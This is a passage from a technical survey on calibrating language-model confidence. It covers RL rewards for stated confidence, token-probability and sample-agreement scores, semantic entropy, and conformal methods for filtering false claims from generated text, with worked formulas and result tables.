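Training a model to state its confidence goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022). As Damani and colleagues describe it, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples in which the target confidence was the model's measured accuracy. Damani and colleagues themselves use reinforcement learning, with a reward that subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual point for a right answer:

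$$R = y - (p - y)^2$$

As in the Brier score, *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average under right-or-wrong grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

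Right-or-wrong grading pays the same whatever the model states, while the new reward pays most for stating 70%. In general, if *q* is the true chance of being right, the average reward is

$$q^2 - (p - q)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance, leaving only *q*². This is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that is easier to rate.

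A reward for calibration alone would not have this property. A model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0%, whereas an accurate 70% would incur an average penalty of 0.21. Replacing the squared error with some other proper scoring rules would also bring back the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 10% scores −0.23 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

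In Damani and colleagues' experiment, this reward lowered the calibration error to 0.03 on the kind of questions used in training, with 62% of answers right. On the six unfamiliar sets, the error was 0.21. The model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving the number. Without the analysis, the errors were 0.09 and 0.26. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards for the same analysis barely helped (its errors were 0.34 and 0.39), so most of the improvement came from the reward.

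Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use the same reward, written out as 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The training left the model's internal states largely unchanged. Guo and colleagues infer that it sharpened a confidence signal the model already had, which fits the evidence from Miao and Ungar.

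### Low numbers that a model rarely produces

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model generates, so a model that rarely states low confidence has few chances to learn when doing so would be rewarded. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers to math problems, even though many answers were wrong.

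The mathematics shows how strong this effect is. Let π*ᵢ* be the probability that the model states confidence value *i*, *uᵢ* the average reward for that value and *J* the average reward over all values. Training pushes the model's score for value *i* by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose the right confidence for an answer is 30%, but the model outputs 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. Training's push toward 30% is then about 0.004. If the model output the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward and found that its stated confidence was still concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

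CalibSFT adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's grade, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 60%, so right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target value, and the model is trained to imitate the reasoning only in right responses.

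Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, ran into a similar shortage of low numbers in a preregistered experiment. Gemma 3 4B stated close to the maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions but got only 57% right. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other questions ten times each and set target confidences from 5% to 95% according to how many answers were right. Following the plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

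Most of the remaining targets were 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 points. The plan required the project to stop at that point.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance. But accuracy fell again, this time by 7.5 points, and nearly all the stated values were either 5% or 95%. Answers with "95%" were right 77% of the time and those with "5%" were right 22% of the time, so the model had become a two-stage display with inaccurate labels. A stated "95%" multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 3.4, much more than the values stated most often by the released models that Dai and Wang tested. The result needs replication, since Cacioli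 tried the second version only after seeing the first one fail.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The target for the first number is the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether this particular answer is right. When they swapped the two targets, their 7B model remained about as well calibrated on familiar math problems but was worse calibrated on all three unfamiliar tests.

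The following table compares the original models with the same models after calibration training. For CALIBER it uses the number stated after reasoning.

| Method and model | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions | AUROC, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT plus Damani's reward, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
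| Finlay and colleagues, 7B model | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.47 → 0.16 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B model | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.60 → 0.75 |

The test sets differ, so the table can't rank the methods. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-8B trained with Damani's reward but without CalibSFT had errors of 0.14 on familiar questions and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. CALIBER's results on familiar questions may be slightly too good, because Finlay and colleagues used the same math questions to choose which version of each model to report.

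In every row, training reduced the error on unfamiliar questions, but it remained much larger than on familiar ones. The averages also include some poor results. Finlay and colleagues' models got only about 5% of the questions right on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Training reduced the 7B model's calibration error on it from 0.72 to 0.30, but the model's average stated confidence was still roughly 35%.

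Better calibration did not always help to identify wrong answers either. On graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.09, while its AUROC stayed at about 0.58. Training had lowered the model's stated confidence to better match its accuracy, but had not made it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A rival method in the same study came close to the flat report described earlier. On familiar math problems, its calibration error was only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.51.

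Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", which resembles a three-stage alarm. With CalibSFT, the AUROC was 0.80 on familiar questions and 0.68 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.86 and 0.71 when the model stated percentages. The coarser scale reduced discrimination somewhat, though less on unfamiliar questions.

### A warning during the reasoning

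All these methods attach a number to a whole answer. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer cost 2 points without a marker and nothing with one. If *q* is the chance that the final answer is right, inserting a marker pays off when

$$3.5q > 5q - 2(1 - q)$$

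This holds when *q* is below about 57%. The rewards thus set the threshold of a binary alarm, and different rewards would move it.

The researchers added a small detector that uses the internal state around the marker to decide whether to search for more information. Together, the marker and the detector triggered a search for 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 15% for the original model. About 83% of the searches concerned wrong answers. Searching at random would have given a PPV of about 71%, because the trained model got about that share of its answers wrong across the study's six sets of questions.

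## Confidence read from token probabilities and repeated answers

Confidence scores based on token probabilities or on agreement among repeated answers don't require retraining the model. However, token probabilities are not always accessible, and generating repeated answers takes many times the computation of a single answer.

### How to compute the scores

Suppose a model answers a question *x* with a text *y* of *T* tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

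$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Long answers get low scores whether or not they are true. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each give a product of only 35%. The length-normalized form corrects for this by taking the geometric mean, which brings the score back to 90%:

$$p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

A method called P(True), from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, has the model judge an answer. A program shows the model the question and a proposed answer *a*, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability that the next token is "True":

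$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"True"} \mid x, a, \text{request for a verdict})$$

The model doesn't write a number here, as it does when it states its confidence.

Sample agreement needs only the text of the answers. If *a*₀ is the answer to be scored and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are *k* further answers to the same question, the score is the share that match it:

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_j \equiv a_0]$$

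The sign ≡ means "has the same meaning as". *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, and uses a second, smaller language model to check this.

Semantic entropy uses the same grouping to measure how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. If *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy in bits is

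$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and one bit if they divide evenly between two meanings. Low entropy therefore corresponds to high confidence.

### Why token probability is not the probability of truth

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 25%, "The capital is Canberra" 20% and "Sydney" 15%. It gives the right answer 85% of the time, but no wording has a probability above 40%. The entropy over the four wordings is 1.9 bits, which suggests a very uncertain model. The entropy over the two meanings, Canberra and Sydney, is 0.6 bits. Paraphrases inflate the first figure, and *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes this as the limitation that semantic entropy addresses.

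A fluent false sentence can easily score higher than a correct one-word answer. Suppose another model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as six tokens, with a probability of 98% for each of the first five and 40% for "Sydney". The length-normalized score is 84%, because five of the six tokens were easy to predict, while the first model's correct one-word answer scores 40%.

Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because each option has a single letter. A researcher can rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D so that they add up to 100%. By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that open-ended text has no single target sequence to score, since many different texts would be valid answers.

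### After a long chain of reasoning

Suppose a reasoning model writes a chain *r* before its answer *a*. The chance that it gives this answer at all is an average over every chain it might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of its final answer depends on the one chain of reasoning it wrote. Suppose six out of ten chains end with "so the answer is B" and the other four with "so the answer is C". After any of these chains, the model will almost certainly repeat the letter it has just written, so the token probability is close to 100% in all ten cases. Sample agreement estimates the probability of an answer across all the chains the model could write, and gives 60% for B.

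Michael and colleagues warn that reasoning before an answer biases the answer's token probability, a problem they encountered in their preregistered comparison. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a strong effect in models that process images and text. The models reasoned and answered, then did so again with the earlier text still in their input. After one round, the probability of the answer rose to nearly 100%.

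Models also often settle on an answer long before they finish reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41–52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after a trial answer first matched the final one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that confidence in the final answer tends to jump rather than rise gradually. For Gemma 4 26B, the jump often came after only 13–23% of the reasoning, compared with 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

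Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Althoubi then fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. In the 8B model, the answer's token probability had a positive weight without reasoning and a negative one with it. In the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes. Althoubi concludes that a confident final token predicts an error when reasoning is on. But the negative weight doesn't show that high token probability predicts errors by itself, because the other five signals may already capture its useful information.

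Response length alone was a strong signal in the same study, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended math, where harder problems lead to longer responses. On multiple-choice questions, the range was only 0.52 to 0.80. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" also seemed to work for Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. A new confidence signal for reasoning models should at least outperform response length.

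### Comparisons with stated confidence

Three older studies are often cited for opposite conclusions about which signal is best, but they did not compare the same things. In 2023, Tian and colleagues favored stated confidence. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. Tian and colleagues could not get token probabilities, so they used the frequencies of answers among ten samples. Ni and colleagues used real token probabilities, but their prompt also asked the model whether it was certain.

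In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested how much such choices matter. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Each model gave a short answer and a stated confidence. The researchers then read the answer's token probability twice, once with just the question before it and once with the full prompt that had produced it. They kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade the same both times.

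| Score for the same answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence appears better at separating right answers from wrong ones when only the question is used, but worse when the original prompt is used. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the method with the higher AUROC changed, and the difference was statistically clear both times. The same was true of calibration error in 8 combinations. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed similar shifts.

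Averaging the token score's calibration error hides large changes in both directions. The average token score was 15% with the question alone, usually below the model's accuracy, and 73% with the original prompt, above accuracy in all 20 combinations. Which prompt gave the better-calibrated score therefore depended largely on how many questions the model got right.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and not from the request for a confidence. A likely reason is the wording problem. Without that instruction, a model would often answer in a full sentence, so the probability of a bare "Canberra" partly measures how likely the model is to be brief. Results for multiple-choice questions fit this explanation, since the winner on AUROC never changed there. (The baseline prompt for those questions already asked for a letter only.)

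The grading rule matters too. When the researchers required an exact match instead of accepting any answer that contained the right name, the difference between the calibration errors shifted by 0.18 in favor of the token score when the prompt was the question alone, but hardly changed with the original prompt.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. On trivia questions, the models stated 11 points more confidence in the standard form of a correct answer than in another accepted form. Across all four sets of questions, their stated confidence in the correct answer was only about 6 points higher than in a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it was lower.

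For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence had similar calibration errors, with stated confidence often slightly better. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were far less clustered, with fewer than 1% at multiples of 5%. All three models had reasoned before answering, which biases token probabilities, so these results don't show how good token probabilities would be without that reasoning.

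### What token probabilities can separate

Cacioli's signal detection study avoids that bias because its four small models answered trivia questions directly. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, each model answered 8,000 questions at seven levels of randomness, for 224,000 answers in total. On one set of questions, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.85. Splitting the answers at the median score gives a two-stage display. The shares for the lower half below follow from the published overall and upper-half figures:

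| Model | Right overall | Right in the upper half | Right in the lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 48% | 74% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 58% | 83% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63% | 80% | 45% |

For the base version of Llama, a score in the upper half multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 3.1. The red light in the container plant has a much larger factor, 16, but it covers only 16% of containers, while the upper-half stage covers half of all answers. The scores were least informative on science and technology questions for all four models, so a stage's PPV would probably need to be measured separately for each subject.

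This study also shows that a grading error can create a finding. Earlier versions reported that more accurate models had less informative token probabilities. Cacioli then discovered that the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly because it failed to recognize correct names inside longer sentences. With corrected grades, the relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

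Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared token probabilities, stated confidence and sample agreement in nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The averages over 36 combinations of models and question sets were:

| Signal | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole response, length-normalized | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
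| Token probability of the final answer, length-normalized | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

For these models, whether one can get repeated answers matters much more than the choice between token probability and stated confidence. The researchers had picked the best of ten prompts for stated confidence, so a careless prompt did not put that method at a disadvantage.

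AUROCs from different tests are hard to compare, because lucky guesses limit how high they can go on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. No signal from the model can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those pairs count half, and the highest possible AUROC is

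$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Althoubi applies this to Gemma 3 12B, which got 39% of a set of four-option science questions right. By this estimate, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the AUROC ceiling is 0.735. Sample agreement's AUROC of 0.605 looks less poor against that ceiling than against a perfect score of 1.

### The cost of repeated answers

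Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating the original, and still gives only a rough score. If the true agreement rate is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten answers and 5 points with 100. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers' meanings. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and software has to check each pair in both directions.

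*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) notes that some methods save computation by stopping once the answers so far agree. Zollo and colleagues instead do the repeated sampling in advance. They have the model answer each of 400 questions twice and record whether the two answers match. A single match reveals little about one question, but the share of matches among many questions with similar token scores estimates the average agreement at that score. A program can then convert a new answer's token score into an expected agreement rate without sampling more answers.

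Recalibration lowered the calibration error of the whole-response token score from 0.20 to 0.07 but, as usual, hardly changed the AUROC, which stayed at about 0.65. Training a small classifier on the model's internal state raised the AUROC to 0.71, well below the 0.84 from 100 repeated answers. How well recalibration works also depends on the questions. When the researchers fitted it on one set of math problems and used it on another, the calibration error was 0.14, worse than the 0.10 of the original score.

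### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement among repeated answers shows how strongly a model favors an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time.

Tan and colleagues measured how well several methods detect such errors. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same as the original. They then tested each method on these repeated errors and on errors that varied between samples, with right answers for comparison in both cases. The averages over four models and two sets of questions were:

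| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same classifier plus one on another model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy had to fail on the repeated errors because the researchers selected them for having almost no variation. It can do worse than chance because many right answers vary a little more. The drop for the other methods is more informative because it shows that a model that always gives the same wrong answer also tends to assign it a high token probability and judge it true.

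Larger models made fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The share of mistakes that can't be caught by checking whether a model's answers agree may therefore grow as models improve. However, different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A second model can thus provide independent evidence, as a human operator with a separate gauge does for an alarm.

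Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. In Althoubi's experiment, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same math problem matched from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 49% for Qwen3-32B, and the chance also rose on each of the four other tests. On the math problems, the AUROC of agreement for the 8B model was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without it. But the models also made far fewer mistakes with reasoning, as the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight answers were right fell from an average of 37% to 14%.

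Althoubi used other confidence signals to weight the votes among eight answers. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than a majority vote that counted the answers equally.

High agreement can also have a low positive predictive value. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs and didn't record the exact model version. Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

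### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its token probabilities. With a commercial model, access depends on the provider. When Michael and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens for GPT-4o and none for its reasoning model o3. DeepSeek's models provided none that the researchers could use.

OpenAI's later models seem to follow a similar pattern. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message from several GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (A logprob is the logarithm of a token probability.) According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returned logprobs with reasoning turned off, but returned an empty list when the user required the answer in a fixed data format. These are users' tests of models that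 OpenAI has since replaced, and its current models may behave differently.

GPT-5.1 gave users token probabilities only when reasoning was turned off. Those probabilities were more meaningful because no preceding chain of thought had biased them. On problems that need reasoning, users without access to the probabilities can still ask the model to state its confidence or pay for repeated answers.

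## Building graded warnings for generated text

Engineers can turn a confidence score for text into a graded warning in much the same way as they would a sensor reading. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, describe an alarm that uses sound to detect vehicles hidden at a blind junction. On some of their recordings, each labelled with whether a vehicle was coming, they chose the lowest threshold that kept false alarms within a set limit and fitted a curve that converts the alarm's raw score into the probability of a vehicle. On recordings they had held back, the curve reduced the calibration error from 0.167 to 0.034.

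With text, someone first has to decide what counts as one case and what makes it true.

### From a passage to scored claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, labeled claims by hand as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the first two as true. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) but accepts only supported claims. An opinion such as "her finest novel" counts as true under the first rule and probably as an error under the second, so an accuracy of 95% would mean different things in the two studies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider defining correctness in open-ended text an open research problem.

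The next step is to split the passage into claims, usually with a second language model. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o-mini rewrite each answer as claims of at most 15 words, with names in place of pronouns so that each claim makes sense alone. The size of the claims affects the measured accuracy. If "She was born in Toronto in 1942" has the wrong year, it counts as one false claim when kept whole, but as one true claim and one false claim when split by place and year.

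Each claim then needs a score. Abbasli and colleagues combine two of the signals from the previous section:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{frequency} + (1-w) \times \text{verification}$$

Frequency is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. Verification is the model's stated confidence in the claim or, for open models, the average probability of its tokens. The researchers choose the weight *w* separately for each model.

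If there is a reference text, a much smaller model can judge whether it supports the claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that such models did at least as well as language models that rated each claim, with a small fraction of the computation. Asking the language models for a number worked better than asking for yes or no. Asking the model that wrote the claim has a further drawback, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

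Finally, people or software must check a sample of claims from the same task, written by the same model and split in the same way. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled the answers to 50 questions from each of three tasks themselves, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès needed far more data for *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), so they had a language model compare the claims in 8,516 short biographies with Wikipedia. Their labels are less certain than Mohri and Hashimoto's.

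### From scores to stages

Accuracy should rise with the score, and a fitted curve shows how fast. The logistic method, also called Platt scaling, assumes an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

where *s* is the score, *p* is the probability that the claim is true, and *a* and *b* are the two numbers to fit.

Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve of accuracy against score, assuming only that the curve never falls. It sorts the checked claims by score and merges neighboring groups wherever accuracy drops. Suppose three neighboring groups of 20 claims each have accuracies of 60%, 50% and 80%. The second is lower than the first, so the method merges them at 55% and leaves the third at 80%.

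Isotonic regression follows the data more closely, so it generally needs more checked claims. Zollo and colleagues use a theorem that limits its calibration error after *n* checked cases to the order of

$$n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$$

Ignoring the logarithm, halving this limit takes 64 times as many cases. The limit is for the worst case and assumes that new cases come from the same population as the checked ones. Zollo and colleagues apply it to agreement between a model's answers, so in their study it does not limit the error in predicting truth.

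A confidence score can have a low calibration error and still be nearly useless. When Abbasli and colleagues applied the logistic method to Mistral 7B's whole answers to trivia questions, the calibration error fell to 0.010, but the Brier score was 0.250, the same as if the model had stated 50% every time.

The thresholds between stages should come from the costs of errors. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, give the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an editor can keep a claim, check it or delete it. A check takes 3 minutes and always settles the matter. A false claim that gets through costs 30 minutes to put right, and deleting a true one costs 5 minutes because someone has to find the information again. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected costs in minutes are

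$$\text{keep: } 30(1-p), \qquad \text{check: } 3, \qquad \text{delete: } 5p$$

The editor should keep claims with a probability above 90%, delete those below 60% and check the rest. These two thresholds create three stages.

The engineer then measures each stage on claims that played no part in fitting the curve. In this invented example, 150 of 1,000 such claims are false:

| Stage | Claims | False | Share true | Standard error | 95% interval |
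|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 35 | 95% | 0.8 points | 93–97% |
| Middle | 200 | 45 | 77.5% | 3.0 points | 72–83% |
| Low | 100 | 70 | 30% | 4.6 points | 21–39% |

The standard error for a stage with *n* claims and a share *a* of true ones is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The low stage is the strongest warning, since 70% of the claims it flags are false (its positive predictive value). It multiplies the odds that a claim is false by about 13, close to the factor of 16 for the red light in the container plant. A display could label the high stage "95% true (665 of 700 checked)". If the editor keeps, checks or deletes each claim according to its stage, the total for the 1,000 claims is 1,800 minutes, compared with 3,000 for checking everything and 4,500 for checking nothing.

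Suppose the editor moves to a harder subject where 40% of the claims are false, and the scores otherwise behave the same. The high stage still receives 665 of every 850 true claims and 35 of every 150 false ones. Of 1,000 new claims, it would receive about 469 true and 93 false ones, so its accuracy would be 83%.

| Stage | Claims per 1,000 | Share true | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 → 563 | 95% → 83% | Keep → check |
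| Middle | 200 → 229 | 77.5% → 48% | Check → delete |
| Low | 100 → 208 | 30% → 10% | Delete → delete |

This is the same base-rate effect as in the container plant. The high stage's interval of 93–97% did not reflect it, because the interval covers only sampling error within one task. If the editor kept acting on the old labels, 1,000 claims would take about 3,600 minutes instead of 2,340. The low stage's warnings become more reliable, with their PPV for a false claim rising from 70% to 90%, but the high stage, which works as an all-clear, becomes unsafe.

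The example also assumes scores with an AUROC of 0.81, but the claim-level scores that Abbasli and colleagues tested on trivia reached only 0.55 to 0.62.

### Removing claims to reach a target

The stages above let the user decide what to do with a doubtful claim. Conformal methods instead set a target error rate and remove or flag enough claims to meet it. They are named after conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that makes few assumptions about the data.

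Mohri and Hashimoto treat a whole passage as one case. For each of *n* checked passages, they find the lowest safe threshold, meaning that every claim scoring at or above it is true. They sort these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and use the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 checked passages and an α of 10%, this is the 90th. They delete every claim in a new passage that scores below it, and a language model joins the remaining claims into readable text. The guarantee is

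$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee assumes that the new passage is exchangeable with the checked ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. Its lowest safe threshold is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions, and the chosen threshold is high enough in at least 90 of them. The guarantee also assumes that joining the claims neither adds nor removes any.

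The method works even when the scores are inaccurate, but it then deletes more true claims along with the false ones.

| Study and task | Chance that every claim is true | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies | From 25–30% to about 80% | About half |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, search questions | From 78% to about 93% | About three-quarters |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, math problems | From 75% to about 90% | About 90% |
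| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions | 90% target | 24%, or 39% with better scores |
| Cherian and colleagues, same questions with a flexible target | Between 50% and 85%, depending on the passage | At least 70% in most passages |

The first study used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-3.5 Turbo. One biography GPT-4 wrote described a Romanian activist's party, political campaigns and work as a historian. Filtering left only his name, dates and region, and the fact that he was a political activist.

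The guarantee holds only on average, across both new passages and the possible samples of checked passages used to set the threshold. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly fitted a threshold on half of their 50 passages and tested it on the other half, the share of fully true passages had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 passages at a time.

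Averaging over passages is a bigger problem for users. Suppose 80% of requests concern famous people and 20% obscure ones. If 95% of the filtered biographies are fully true for the famous people and only 70% for the obscure ones, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds. Cherian and colleagues found lower reliability for people whose Wikipedia pages had few visitors. They set a stricter threshold for such people, which removes more text where the model knows less. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also adapts the threshold, using a numerical summary of each request.

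The flexible target in the last row of the table comes close to a likelihood alarm for whole passages. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% target would have removed nearly the whole answer. The flexible target kept nearly all of it and gave a 63% chance that the remaining text contained no false claim. In tests, these percentages matched the observed frequencies well.

A method that uses a fixed target can also produce graded warnings if it is run with more than one target. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applies targets of 90% and 95% to the same scored claims, so only the threshold changes. A display could keep all the text and mark which claims pass both thresholds, one or neither. The engineer would still have to count how many claims are true in each group, because the guarantee covers whole passages, not each group of claims.

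Chen and colleagues point out that an empty answer counts as fully true. A filter that emptied 40% of passages could therefore reach its 90% target with errors in one out of six of the others. They recommend also reporting how many answers are not empty, and whether what is left is enough to answer the question.

Other work changes how doubtful claims are handled. Deleting one step of a mathematical argument can leave the next without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) keeps only sets of claims that are both true and coherent. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) argues that this requires knowing which claims depend on which, information that may be missing in practice. Deletion also fails when an answer is a single fact. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes such an answer less specific instead, so it could replace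 "born in Toronto" with "born in Canada". *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model toward passages with high-scoring claims in the first place. It reports that this produces more useful text than deletion does, especially when claims depend on each other.

*IntroConformal* (2026), which covers image descriptions, sets a different target by limiting the average share of false claims among those kept. A passage with one false claim among the 20 kept counts as a failure under Mohri and Hashimoto's rule, but it enters this average as only 5%.

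*GridAnchor* (2026) checks claims from a chain of AI agents that run an energy system. It is designed to keep the average share of its flags that fall on sound claims below a chosen limit, which amounts to setting a minimum PPV for the warning. For each claim, the method calculates the share of sound claims that would score at least as suspicious. If *m* claims arrive together and the limit is *q*, it flags the *k* most suspicious ones, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*th smallest share is at most *kq*/*m*. With 20 claims and a limit of 10%, a single flag needs a score that at most 0.5% of sound claims would reach.

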